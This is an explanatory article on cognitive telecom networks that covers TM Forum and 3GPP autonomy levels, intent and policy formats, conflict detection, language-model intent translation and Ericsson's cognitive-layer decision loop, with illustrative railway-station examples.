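# Cognitive networks in telecommunications: combining learning with explicit policies, and keeping autonomous operation trustworthy

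## What a cognitive network is and how far operators rely on one

A cognitive network is a telecommunications network whose management system observes the network's state, learns from data, reasons about goals that people have set, and changes the network. The word "cognitive" refers to deciding how to configure and repair the equipment, not to carrying calls and data. Ericsson's *Cognitive networks* describes the aim as relieving people of configuration work. People give the system an intent, which is a formal statement of what the network must achieve, and the system finds the settings. Learned models do part of this work. Policies, the explicit rules that people write about what the system must, may or must not do, govern the rest.

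### What an operator runs

An operator's network has three main parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and antennas that phones connect to, and each antenna serves an area called a cell. The transport network is the fibre, microwave links and routers that carry traffic between sites. The core network checks who a subscriber is, sets up the connection, keeps track of the phone as it moves, and links the network to the internet and to other operators.

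Staff watch all three from a network operations centre. In 1962 AT&T opened an early one in New York that gave staff a near-real-time view of the switches handling long-distance calls, according to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026). Today's staff work through operations support systems, the software that collects alarms, measurements, equipment records and work orders. A large operator's equipment raises more alarms in a day than a control room can properly read, according to Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026).

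At six in the evening, a cell beside a railway station might be using 95% of its radio capacity, with downloads badly slowed, while the neighbouring cell has half its capacity free (all figures here are illustrative). An engineer working by hand would notice the alarm, check the load on both cells, and judge whether the peak will pass by itself. If it won't, the engineer can change the threshold at which phones move between the cells, so that those at the edge of the station cell switch to the neighbour. The engineer then checks the load again. If the station cell has dropped to 75% and the neighbour is handling the extra load, the engineer keeps the change. If the neighbour has started to drop calls, the engineer restores the old threshold, which is called a rollback.

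A control loop is software that repeatedly monitors, analyses, decides and acts, then monitors again to check whether the action helped. A script that shifts the threshold every weekday at half past five doesn't make that check, so Zhang and colleagues call it open-loop automation. In closed-loop automation, the measured outcome can trigger a correction. They reserve the word "autonomy" for a loop that also uses predictive or adaptive models to interpret the outcome against stated objectives and constraints, within authorised limits.

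### From fixed rules to learning

Engineers automated parts of this cycle long before networks were called cognitive. Zhang and colleagues describe an early NASA system that polled network devices for their status, stored the responses and applied if-then rules that could adjust selected parameters or produce a diagnosis. In 2001 IBM named the broader goal autonomic computing, meaning computer systems that would configure, heal, optimise and protect themselves. In IBM's design, a software manager repeatedly monitored, analysed, planned and executed, using a shared store of knowledge. Most later designs for self-managing networks, including cognitive networks, are versions of that cycle.

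In 2003 David Clark and three co-authors proposed a "knowledge plane" for the internet. It would be separate from the systems that forward packets, and would use a high-level model of what the network should be doing to diagnose faults and advise on configuration. Two years later Ryan Thomas, Luiz DaSilva and Allen MacKenzie published one of the first definitions of a cognitive network. They defined it as a network with a process that perceives current conditions, plans, decides and acts on them, and learns from the results, all in pursuit of end-to-end goals. Those goals distinguish it from a smart radio that tunes only its own link.

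Mobile operators took a more modest approach. From about 2008, 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, specified self-organising functions for 4G. This software lets a base station discover its neighbours, balances load between cells and tunes the handover of moving phones. These functions were closed loops, but engineers had designed the logic by hand and set the parameters. At the railway station, such a function would move phones at 85% load because an engineer had set that threshold.

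That approach stops working when there are too many cells and services for anybody to tune. Zhang and colleagues write that hand-written rule sets can grow only as far as human teams can engineer, audit and maintain them. A model trained on past weeks can forecast the six o'clock peak and set a different threshold for each cell. More recent designs use learning in every step of the loop. For example, the monitoring function can probe an overloaded network less often and estimate the missing measurements, and the executing function can learn what to try when a planned change fails.

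Learning did not replace the written rules, for practical reasons. *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*, from the independent test laboratory EANTC, reported after tests in 2024 that automated set-up of selected services was already viable. Automated optimisation was still experimental in most parts of the network, because mistakes could do harm and AI models are hard to predict in conditions outside their training. Operators care most about exceptional days, for which they have the least data. A written rule such as "never switch off the last cell covering a hospital" still applies on those days, and an engineer or a regulator can read it. Learning is not always the better tool on ordinary days either. Zhang and colleagues note that, for some tasks, a conventional optimiser satisfies constraints better and is easier to audit.

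EANTC's judgement is about two years old and may already be too cautious. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile in the United States used its autonomous network to make around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, according to its technology chief, quoted in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026). This is the operator's own account, and it includes no comparison with what engineers would have achieved by hand, but it does show an operator using automated changes in the conditions that EANTC worried about.

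### The autonomy levels

The industry measures progress toward autonomous networks on a scale from 0 to 5, like the one for self-driving cars. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, set out its version in *Autonomous Networks* (2019). 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* explains most clearly who does what, dividing the work into five kinds of task. Awareness is knowing what is happening, analysis is finding out why, decision is choosing what to do, and execution is doing it. Intent handling is turning a goal into detailed instructions for the other four and reporting whether the network met it.

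| Level | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | None of the five tasks by itself | All five, with the help of tools |
| 1, assisted | Part of execution and awareness | The rest of those, and all analysis, decisions and intent handling |
| 2, preliminary | All execution; part of awareness and analysis | Shares awareness and analysis; makes every decision; handles intent |
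| 3, intermediate | All execution and awareness; part of analysis and decision | Shares analysis and decisions; handles intent |
| 4, advanced | All execution, awareness, analysis and decision; part of intent handling | Shares intent handling and defines the rules for it |
| 5, full | All five, in every scenario | None of the five as routine |

In the railway station example, at Level 1 the engineer specifies which measurements to collect, reads them, concludes that the cell is overloaded and works out the new threshold. The software gathers some of the data and applies the change. At Level 2, according to 3GPP's *Generic classification of autonomous network level*, the software also flags the problem and traces its cause, using criteria the engineer has specified, and the engineer picks the remedy. At Level 3, the system might choose the threshold itself within a range the engineer allows.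 At Level 4, the engineer sets a target, such as a minimum download speed in the evening, and the system derives the thresholds, applies them and reports whether it met the target.

The 3GPP definitions of Levels 1 to 4 all refer to control information that humans define, which 3GPP explains as information that people can format as rules or policies. Explicit policies therefore remain part of the network even at Level 4. 3GPP also states that, at every level, a decision a person has reviewed takes precedence over a conflicting one the system has generated.

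Accounts of Level 5 differ. Telecoms Tech News describes it as the level where the system sets its own intents. 3GPP's *Concepts and background*, however, describes intent handling as translating an intent that comes from the operator or a customer. On that wording, people would still set the goals at Level 5, and only the translation would be automatic. The 3GPP reading seems more sensible for anyone writing requirements.

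### Why one number can mislead

A TM Forum level describes how work is divided between people and software, but gives little indication of how well the software does its share. Zhang and colleagues, three of whom work at Nokia Bell Labs, wrote their 2026 paper mainly to separate these two things. They profile a system on five axes, only one of which, control delegation, corresponds closely to the TM Forum levels.

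| Axis | Rungs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Decision logic (D) | D0 fixed if-then rules; D1 control programs, rule engines or optimisers with stated objectives; D2 learned controllers; D3 planners that compare alternatives several steps ahead |
| Adaptability (A) | A0 fixed; A1 operators select or tune settings; A2 periodic updates from data, usually under human oversight; A3 continuous self-adjustment within authorised limits |
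| Knowledge (K) | K0 raw measurements; K1 a structured picture of the current state; K2 models of how part of the network behaves; K3 wider sources such as incident records, plus knowledge of the models' own limits |
| Control delegation (C) | C0 people select and approve all substantive actions; C1 the system proposes and a person approves; C2 the system handles routine work and escalates the rest; C3 it acts across a broad scope without approval of each action; C4 it governs itself within a declared domain, under human intent |
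| Interface (I) | I0 device commands; I1 central tools and programming interfaces; I2 intents; I3 conversation and explanation |

The examples show that a system can score high on some axes and low on others, so fluency is a poor guide to which system to trust with a network. An alarm system with fixed thresholds scores near the bottom on nearly every axis. Google's B4, which steers traffic across the company's own wide-area network, scores D1, A1, K2, C2 and I1. It is a conventional optimiser with a good model of its domain and real authority within a narrow scope. An assistant that uses a large language model to draft configuration changes may reach K3 and I3, above B4 on both axes, but still score only C0 or C1 because a person or another system has to commit the change.

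The same thing can happen at the station if one vendor offers a fixed rule that moves phones at 85% load unsupervised, and another offers a forecasting model that compares several remedies, explains its choice and waits for an engineer. The fixed rule has more delegation, with weaker grounds for it. Zhang and colleagues argue that more delegation needs stronger evidence on the other axes, and that verification, rollback and escalation can limit the damage from a poor controller but do not make up for its lack of knowledge.

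The profile's decision-logic axis is not a ranking, since an optimiser at D1 may be safer than a learned controller at D2, and an intent that a machine can check may be safer than a conversation. The paper also describes its scores for historical systems as approximate and qualitative. Two engineers could well score the same product differently, so the profile works better as a list of questions for suppliers than as a way to rank their products.

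### Where operators stand in 2026

Most operators are well short of Level 4 across the whole network, but a growing number have reached it for specific tasks. News coverage tends to conflate the two.

The evidence for whole networks comes mostly from surveys in which executives rate their own companies. A 2025 survey conducted with TM Forum for IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks* found an average level of 1.9. Only 6% of operators reported Level 4, and 22% of executives expected to reach it within three years. According to Fierce Network, TM Forum's March 2026 report placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3, and 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. That survey covered 125 people in 80 companies, so the increase amounts to two or three people and is too small to show a trend. Fierce Network also cites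 a study by the consultancy Accenture in which 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1. This is hard to reconcile with TM Forum's results unless the two studies covered different populations or used different scales, and probably they did both.

Scores for single tasks are higher and vary widely. TM Forum's questionnaire assesses scenarios, each of which is one kind of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. Since 2024, 45 operators have used it to grade themselves on at least one scenario. Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks* gives averages of 3.9 for energy efficiency, service assurance and network optimisation (the last from a small sample), 2.7 for fault management, and 1.9 for change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and configuration from end to end. The change management figure is perhaps the most informative,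 because cognitive networks are meant to make changes safely, and by their own account operators find this the hardest thing to automate. Bain, which works with TM Forum on the questionnaire, also reports that the average for tested scenarios rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7. Operators choose which scenarios to submit, so part of the rise may come from that choice. Across all domains and applications, Bain still places most operators at Level 1 to 2.

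TM Forum has been fairly open about the weaknesses of self-assessment. It had to revise its questionnaires to make scores comparable after the first two dozen operators tried them in 2024, according to its *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*. The 2026 report still found the tool too subjective and too high-level. EANTC wondered at the outset whether operators would answer conservatively or to suit their marketing.

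There was little outside assessment before June 2025, when TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) announced a validation service that audits an operator's own evaluation but does not test the running network. Live testing became available to operators in China only in March 2026, when TM Forum (2026) brought in a Chinese government research academy to test networks against the levels. A certificate from the validation service does not necessarily mean Level 4, because the service recognises levels from Level 2 up.

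The number of Level 4 certificates has nevertheless grown quickly. According to TM Forum's chief executive in TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026), 20 operators now hold 53 certificates, up from six operators with 15, and 87% of the certificates are in Asia. That averages fewer than three scenarios per operator, and a scenario can be narrow. Australia's first certificate, earned in June 2026 by NBN Co, which runs the country's wholesale broadband network, covers service assurance for a single fixed wireless service during a weather condition that bends radio signals. Telecoms Tech News reports that the system predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, applies a fix and can roll it back, all without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That qualification leaves open what counts as non-standard, how often it occurs and who is on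 duty when it does. The same article cites TeckNexus research on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

Telefónica finished 2025 with 12 use cases at Level 4, all in operation by its own account. Its target for the average across its network domains and processes is lower, at 3.75 by 2028, with Level 4 to follow in 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026). Some other operators do not want Level 4 everywhere. An executive at Orange told the IBM Institute for Business Value that his company picks the right level for each domain. The institute's report also found that many domains stop at Level 3 because gaps in data or regulatory limits outweigh the extra return.

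### Three deployments

The Danish network operator TDC NET has used an Ericsson system to save energy in its radio network since May 2024. Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports roughly 5% less energy used per gigabyte in the part of the network where the system ran, and an estimated 800 megawatt-hours saved in 2024. TM Forum certified the level of autonomy, not the energy saving.

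In Malaysia, Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), which runs a national 5G network, automated the detection, diagnosis and repair of radio faults, again with Ericsson. TM Forum validated Level 4 for equipment, communications and environmental faults, three of the five fault categories it assessed. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports DNB's figure that these three categories make up 98% of daily incidents. This measures how much of the workload the system covers, not how many repairs succeed.

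Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison in Indonesia has the largest figures. Its operations centre processes 126,000 anomalies a month with more than 90% diagnostic accuracy, and the system resolves over 80% of faults by itself, according to TM Forum's awards announcement, *From ideas to impact* (2026). An independent panel judged the award entries, but the announcement does not identify who measured the network's performance. Even if the figures are right, up to 12,600 diagnoses a month could be wrong. Before copying the design, an engineer would need to know how many of those led to an automatic change in the live network.

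## Stating goals and rules the network can act on

Before systems like these can change a live network by themselves, people have to define a good result in a form that software can check, which they do mainly with intents. An intent can contain requirements, goals and constraints, according to ETSI's *Intent driven management services for mobile networks* (2026), the European edition of 3GPP's specification TS 28.312. A machine must be able to interpret an intent without ambiguity, and it must be possible to check from network data whether the network has met it, so "Give commuters a good connection" is too vague to qualify.

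### An intent written out

In 3GPP's structure, an intent for the overloaded railway station might look like this (the figures are illustrative).

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Object | The radio network in the area "station district" |
| Target 1 | Average download speed per user, greater than, 5 megabits per second (Mbps) |
| Target 2 | Handover failure rate, less than, 2% |
| Context for target 2 | Load, greater than, 80% |
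| Context for the whole intent | Weekdays, 17:00 to 20:00 |

In 3GPP's terms, an expectation combines an object, its targets and their contexts, and one intent can contain several expectations. The intent in the table leaves out antennas and handover thresholds, so it stays valid after the operator replaces the equipment. Its object is a place because the person making the request may not know which cells serve the station.

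A context and a target both consist of a name, a condition and a value, but the ETSI text requires a separate field for contexts. If the 80% load were listed as a target, software could treat it as a goal and push traffic into the cell until the cell was nearly full.

Once the system has accepted the intent, it reports a status. "Fulfilled" means the network meets the targets, and "degraded" means it used to meet them but no longer does. "Fulfilment failed" means the system has classified the intent as infeasible or has no options left to try, so an engineer on duty would want to see this status first.

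Intents are also translated in steps, from the customer down to the network. A customer might ask for a communication service for a group of vehicles. The service provider turns this into a network service for 500 vehicles on a particular highway, and the network operator turns that into coverage and speed targets for an area. *Autonomous networks with multi-layer, intent-based operation* (Niemöller, Silvander and colleagues, 2023) describes the same process for delay, where the service layer divides the end-to-end limit into budgets and sends the RAN its share. Each step adds numbers that the customer never gave, so a fault in the final settings may have started several steps earlier.

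### Service promises and general conduct

The station example is a service intent, which states what a customer or group of users should get. Many service intents come from a service level agreement, a contract in which the provider commits to targets for measures such as delay and throughput, often with a penalty for missing them.

An operator also needs intents about how the system should behave whatever service it is handling. Niemöller, Mokrushin and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive processes for adaptive intent-based networking*, an article from Ericsson, call these strategic and behavioural intents. One might set a minimum security level for every service that does not specify its own. Others cover legal compliance in each market, how much risk of disruption the operator accepts for a possible gain, and when the system should report to staff or ask them to decide. (A later section deals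 with where to set that last limit.)

Operators have traditionally used hand-coded policies for matters such as risk appetite and legal compliance, and the article proposes replacing these policies with intents that are easier to change. Intents suit risk appetite, which an operator may want to lower before a public holiday and raise afterwards. They suit legal compliance less well, because network data cannot confirm that an intent such as "comply with local regulations" has been met. Somebody still has to list what each regulation requires of the network, which means writing explicit rules again.

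### Three ways to write a policy

3GPP uses "policy" narrowly, to mean an instruction to take a given action when a given condition occurs. In the wider sense, a policy is an explicit rule that people have written, and it can take at least three forms.

| Form | At the railway station (illustrative) | Easy to check | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-condition-action rule | When load passes 85%, move phones at the cell's edge to the neighbour | Whether the action followed the condition | Whether the action helped, and what to do in a situation without a rule |
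| Declared goal | Keep average download speed above 5 Mbps | Whether the measured speed met the threshold | How to reach it, and how much a near miss matters |
| Utility function | Score 1.0 at 5 Mbps or more, 0.8 at 4 Mbps and 0.1 at 1 Mbps | Which of two outcomes scores higher | Whether the scores match what people value, and whether any outcome is unacceptable |

Engineers can test an event-condition-action rule before deployment by feeding it made-up conditions and reading the output. But the designers have to foresee every situation and write a branch for it.

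A declared goal removes that burden but doesn't distinguish small failures from large ones. If the limit on delay is 100 milliseconds, then 110 milliseconds and two seconds both break it. A utility function gives each possible value a score, so 110 milliseconds might lower the score slightly and a serious disruption might lower it a lot. Niemöller and colleagues argue in the 2023 article that this lets a system make sensible choices in situations its designers never considered. That depends on the function being right in those situations too, and people usually design it with ordinary ones in mind.

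Prohibitions, such as the one on switching off the last cell covering a hospital, are declared goals that state what the network must not do. They are especially useful because software can often check them before it acts, without waiting for a measurement.

An operator can use more than one form. In Ericsson's design, old event-condition-action rules remain one source of proposed actions, and a reasoning engine, described in the next section, compares them with actions proposed by learned models. The standards have also moved toward combining forms. A 2024 3GPP working draft proposed adding utility functions to the intent model, and the 2026 specification includes them.

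### Machine-readable forms

TM Forum publishes an intent ontology, which defines a vocabulary and the permitted relations between its terms. It uses the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a web standard for storing knowledge as statements of subject, property and value. *TIO-SHACL* (Martins, Mokrushin and Orlic, 2026) analyses a version of the ontology with 87 classes and 109 properties in 15 modules.

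A sample intent asks for a video service with a throughput of at least 320 kilobits per second. This requires one expectation that the network will deliver a video service and another about the service's properties, joined by an "all of" operator. The second expectation contains a condition that compares the latest throughput measurement with the threshold. This much structure for one number is easy to get wrong. If the writer forgets to declare that throughput is a metric, the file is still valid RDF, but the function that fetches the latest measurement has no proper input. If the writer places the condition directly in the intent, without an expectation around it, the file still loads but its meaning is broken.

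The ontology had no formal check for such mistakes, so Martins, Mokrushin and Orlic of Ericsson Research wrote one and tested it on 133 examples, about half of them deliberately faulty. The check can establish that an intent is well formed, but not that 320 was the number the customer wanted.

3GPP's form is simpler, consisting of the objects, targets and contexts above, plus operations to create, change, suspend and delete an intent. 3GPP's overview shows an example for radio throughput in YAML, a plain-text format of names and values. The specification deliberately leaves out how a supplier's system fulfils an intent. Two products that conform to it can therefore respond differently to the same intent, so a buyer has to test their behaviour as well as their interfaces.

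ETSI's Experiential Networked Intelligence (ENI) group focuses on the system that applies the policies, whereas the TM Forum and 3GPP forms specify the message that a person or another system sends to it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes ENI's framework as an AI-enabled architecture that applies "context-aware, intent-based policies", meaning policies that derive from an intent and depend on the situation.

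### Detecting and settling conflicts

Developers of conventional software can compare requirements before writing code, but operators add intents while the network is running, so the system has to compare each new intent with those already in force. 3GPP places this check in the translation stage, when the system works out what an intent requires of the network. The check must also cover requirements that reached the system by other routes.

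Some conflicts are visible in the wording, as when one intent allows a kind of traffic and another forbids it. Others can be detected only with facts about the network. For example, a request to give one computer access conflicts with a standing policy that blocks all dormitories if the computer is in a dormitory.

Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026), in *NetInspector*, tested whether language models detect such conflicts, using synthetic requests for campus, company and wide-area networks. The models missed between 32% and 58% of the conflicts, depending on the model and the prompt. (The paper's abstract gives a narrower range, 35% to 48%.) A random forest, an older kind of classifier that combines many decision trees, missed only 6% using human-defined features, but raised false alarms on 16% of the harmless pairs. The language models were mostly small and are now dated, so current ones might do better.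 But Zhang, Hu and Gu attribute the misses largely to missing facts, since the models had to guess the network layout and group membership. Giving the models tools to look these up, which an operator could do without waiting for a better model, reduced the share of missed conflicts by more than 30 percentage points.

The definition of a conflict is open to dispute. In one of the paper's examples, a group of users has a guaranteed minimum of 40 Mbps and a maximum of 60 Mbps on a link that carries 50. Zhang, Hu and Gu label this a conflict, but a maximum does not oblige the network to deliver 60 Mbps, so any speed from 40 to 50 would satisfy both limits. Two guarantees of 30 Mbps for separate groups on that link would be a clearer conflict. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) found a similar problem with access-control rules. Flagging every pair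 of overlapping rules with opposite actions produces many false alarms, because some of those overlaps have no effect on traffic.

Once the system has found a conflict, it can settle it in several ways. It can tell the requester what it is able to deliver and let them choose, which 3GPP calls negotiation. It can also apply a rule of precedence. The design in *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (2026) applies a resolution policy repeatedly before it activates anything, and passes whatever remains to the operator. The system needs a full list of conflicts before it starts, since fixing one can create another. Where both goals are legitimate and the network can partly meet each, as with delay and energy, the usual method is to weigh them. (Two running loops can also work against each other when their intents are compatible, which is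 a separate problem for a later section.)

### What belongs in a weight and what in a rule

Suppose a system can choose among three configurations and has scored each from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less delay or less energy use. All figures are illustrative.

| Option | Delay score | Energy score | Total with delay 0.7, energy 0.3 | Total with delay 0.3, energy 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
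| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

In the first case, B wins with a total of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. With the weights reversed, C wins. If the weights add up to 1, the choice switches from C to B when the weight on delay passes 0.375, and from B to A when it passes 0.8. Any weight between those values selects B, so the operator doesn't need to know the exact weight.

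A hard rule that the delay score must be at least 0.8 would exclude C whatever the weights are. With the energy-heavy weights, B would then win by 0.69 to 0.44.

A weight sets how much extra delay the network will accept for a given energy saving, so a large enough saving can make up for any delay. If the delay under C would break a contract or hold up an emergency call, no energy saving should justify it, and the limit belongs in a rule. A weight suits the choice between A and B, because B accepts slightly more delay to save a lot of energy, reasonable people could prefer either, and the operator's preference may change with the price of electricity.

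Rules have drawbacks too. A minimum delay score of 0.95 would leave only A, the worst option for energy. If somebody else required an energy score of at least 0.7, no option would pass, and the system would have to report that the intents cannot all be met. Operators therefore benefit from setting few hard rules and deciding in advance who may relax them.

A hard limit is safer in milliseconds than in scores, because scores depend on how the delay curve is drawn. If an engineer redrew the curve so that C's delay, unchanged in milliseconds, scored 0.8 instead of 0.4, C would pass the rule. It would also win even with the delay-heavy weights, at 0.83, although nobody had changed the rule or the weights.

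### Unwritten goals and misleading KPIs

In the design that Niemöller and colleagues set out in 2020, the system acts only to serve an intent. They warn that people must therefore write down even goals that staff would regard as "common sense". In a hypothetical case, the intent is to cut energy use at night while keeping average download speed above 5 Mbps, and a rural cell carries almost no traffic after midnight. Switching the cell off would save energy and leave the average unchanged, so the software would meet its intent in full and every report would show success. But nobody in the area could call an ambulance. An engineer would have left the cell on without being told. Asking experienced engineers which changes they would refuse to make, and why, is probably the best way to find such goals before the system goes live.

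A KPI can mislead in a similar way when it stands in for something harder to measure. Imagine ten users who each get 6 Mbps. A controller changes the settings so that eight users near the antenna get 9 Mbps and two at the edge get 1 Mbps. The average rises to 7.4 Mbps, but the two users at the edge can no longer watch a video. A cell can also improve its rate of dropped calls by refusing callers with a weak signal, because their calls never start. The remedy is to pair each KPI with one that would get worse if the system took such a shortcut. 3GPP does this in its examples for download speed, which list the share of users below 5 Mbps next to the average.

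### Errors in translation

Even a well-chosen goal can change when it is translated into a form the network can act on. People tend to make requests in ordinary language, and many recent designs use a language model to turn these into formal intents.

*Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration* (Martins, Mokrushin and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on requests such as one for a gaming service with at most 10 milliseconds of delay. Software then checked the form of each intent and whether any service in the operator's catalogue could satisfy it. The system produced the expected result in 90% of runs on plain requests and 87% on harder ones, which mentioned qualities the catalogue did not cover. It rejected every impossible request. During development, the models had invented requirements, such as a limit on frame rate, that no service in the catalogue could express. Giving them a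 list of the available metrics raised success on the harder requests from 61% to 87%.

These results come from few examples. Each of the six models ran each request five times, so the 90 runs on impossible requests covered only three requests, and the 120 harder runs covered four. The definition of success was also generous, because a run succeeded if the system picked the right service. GPT-5 did so in 95% of the harder runs but recovered only 75% of the requirements. When asked for "ultra-low latency" and a high frame rate, it sometimes omitted both. A customer could therefore receive a service that looked suitable even though the intent left out the one requirement that mattered.

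*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) reports a larger test, in which ten small open models were given 716 requests to place software on a cluster of six machines, some at the network's edge and some in the cloud. The task differs from radio management, but both involve turning a sentence into measurable requirements. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.943 on a measure that balances missed requirements against wrong ones. It translated 87.9% of valid requests entirely correctly and made at least one error in the rest, about one in eight.

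*Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (2026) describes a translator that uses a fixed table, rather than a language model, to map everyday KPI names to 3GPP's. Its evaluation counts the share of individual fields that are correct, but the network acts on the whole intent. If an intent has ten fields and each is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, only about 82% of intents are entirely right. The difference between per-field and whole-intent accuracy matters when reading a supplier's claims.

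Most of the errors Ahmed and colleagues found in their strongest models involved values the model had to look up. Given a request for the machine with the lowest memory use, the model found the right machine but copied its storage figure, 18%, instead of its memory figure, 34.27%. The only condition in another request was that processor use stay below 40%, but the model added a requirement to place the software at the edge.

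The models did worse on requests they should have refused. At best, they rejected 191 of 195 contradictory, garbled or otherwise unusable requests. Ahmed and colleagues then reworded all the requests the way busy people write, with background remarks, reordered conditions or typing errors, and retested the two most accurate model families. Rejection rates fell in 15 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When a model accepted a bad request, it often kept the part it could interpret and left out the rest without comment.

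Ahmed and colleagues recommend adding a conventional program that checks looked-up values and tests whether the requirements are consistent. This would catch the wrong memory figure and many of the contradictions, but it would not reliably catch a requirement the model had left out, because the remaining requirements can still be consistent. To catch omissions, the person who made the request needs to see the finished intent in plain words before it takes effect.

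## Building the decision loop from learned models and explicit rules

Even a perfectly translated intent doesn't specify which change to make, so the control loop has to decide. In 2020, Ericsson published an early complete design for such a loop and named it the cognitive layer. It combines learned models with written rules, and later designs differ mostly in which decisions they assign to each.

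### The parts of the cognitive layer

Niemöller and colleagues built the cognitive layer from a knowledge base, a reasoning engine and a set of agents. The knowledge base stores the intents and the current state of the network. The reasoning engine compares the two and, where it finds a gap, looks for actions that would close it. The engine is general-purpose, and the telecom expertise comes from the agents, each of which has a role. The following examples illustrate roles the agents might have at the overloaded railway station.

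| Role | Task | With a learned model | With a written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Keeps the knowledge base up to date | Estimates from traffic data how many users have poor video | Records an overload when load passes 85% |
| Proposer | Suggests a change | Suggests tonight's handover threshold from past weeks | Suggests moving phones at the cell's edge to the neighbour |
| Predictor | Estimates what a change would do to the KPIs | Forecasts the load on both cells after the move | Assumes that each moved phone adds an average load |
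| Evaluator | Compares the proposals | Estimates what a missed target would cost | Removes proposals that break a policy, then picks the cheapest |
| Actuator | Makes the change | Rarely needed | Sends the new threshold to the base station |

Ericsson's *AI agents in the telecommunication network architecture* defines an agent broadly enough to include software that follows fixed rules, so the word does not imply a language model here.

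To join the loop, an agent needs an entry in the knowledge base that describes its interface, role and capabilities. When the reasoning engine needs a proposal, it looks up the agents whose entries fit. Engineers can therefore replace a model with a better version without re-releasing the whole system. Since an old rule and a new model can both make proposals for the same problem, an operator can introduce learning gradually and keep the rules that already work.

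The arrangement depends on accurate entries. If an entry lists a model as suitable for any cell, but engineers trained the model only on city cells, the engine will also use it in the countryside. A good entry would state the conditions that the training data covers.

### One cycle, from contract to deployment

Niemöller and colleagues tried the design on a virtual network function (VNF), a network function such as a firewall that runs as software on ordinary servers. The intent came from a service level agreement with strict delay and throughput targets, and the system had to decide how to deploy the function to meet them.

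The engineers first prepared a proposer offline. They ran the service in a test environment under a range of loads and varied the settings in its deployment template, a file that describes the parts of the service and how to install them. They measured how the settings affected the KPIs and trained a model on those measurements to recommend settings for a given target. After that, the loop ran as follows.

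1. The intent arrives in the knowledge base. The service does not exist yet, so the gap between the wanted state and the observed state is wide.
2. The reasoning engine finds that the trained proposer fits the intent and asks it for a proposal. The proposer returns a fully configured template.
3. A predictor estimates the result. It uses a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state for a given current state and action. It learns these probabilities by watching what earlier actions led to.
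4. An evaluator checks the proposal against every intent in force and weighs the expected gain against the risk. If the risk or the models' uncertainty is too high, the system asks a technician to decide.
5. An actuator passes the approved template to the orchestrator, the software that installs and connects network functions.
6. The loop starts again. It checks whether the new function meets its targets, corrects it if necessary, and otherwise looks for a way to deliver the same service with fewer resources.

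The same cycle handles installation, tuning and repair. If a server fails after installation, the failure creates a new gap between the wanted and observed states, and the engine looks for proposals to close it. Nobody has to write a separate workflow for that failure, but some agent must still be able to propose a remedy.

Niemöller and colleagues report that the system went from the agreement to the deployed function without human intervention. They give no figures for the delay or throughput it achieved, do not say how many deployments they tried, and do not compare the results with those of an engineer or a rule-based workflow. The experiment is therefore evidence that the components can work together, but it does not show how good the decisions were.

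### Choosing between two proposals

Decision quality depends heavily on steps 3 and 4. Suppose the loop has two proposals for placing a function, one in a nearby data centre and one in a cheaper data centre further away. Missing the delay target costs 30 (all figures are illustrative).

| Proposal | Cost of deployment | Probability of meeting the target | Expected cost of a miss | Expected total |
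|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, nearby | 8 | 0.95 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 2, further away | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 × 30 = 6.0 | 11.0 |

Proposal 1 is better even though it costs more to deploy. If the penalty for a miss were only 20, the two would tie at 9, and with a lower penalty Proposal 2 would be better. The operator therefore needs roughly accurate estimates of both the penalty and the probabilities.

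Suppose the predictor has data on only 20 placements like Proposal 2, and 19 of them met the target. It estimates the probability of success at 0.95 rather than the true 0.80. The expected total for Proposal 2 falls to 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.5, so the system chooses it, and the operator pays 11 on average instead of 9.5. Such luck is not especially rare, since a placement that succeeds 80% of the time will succeed at least 19 times in 20 about 7% of the time. A smaller error would also change the choice, because the system picks Proposal 2 whenever its estimated probability exceeds 0.85.

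This can happen even when the predictor makes the same proportional error for both proposals. If it estimates the probability of a miss at half its true value for each, its estimates become 0.975 and 0.90, and the expected totals become 8.75 and 8.0. Proposal 2 wins again, because understating risk helps the riskier option more. Adding proposers can make the problem worse, because the more proposals the evaluator compares, the more likely it is to select one whose results the predictor has overestimated.

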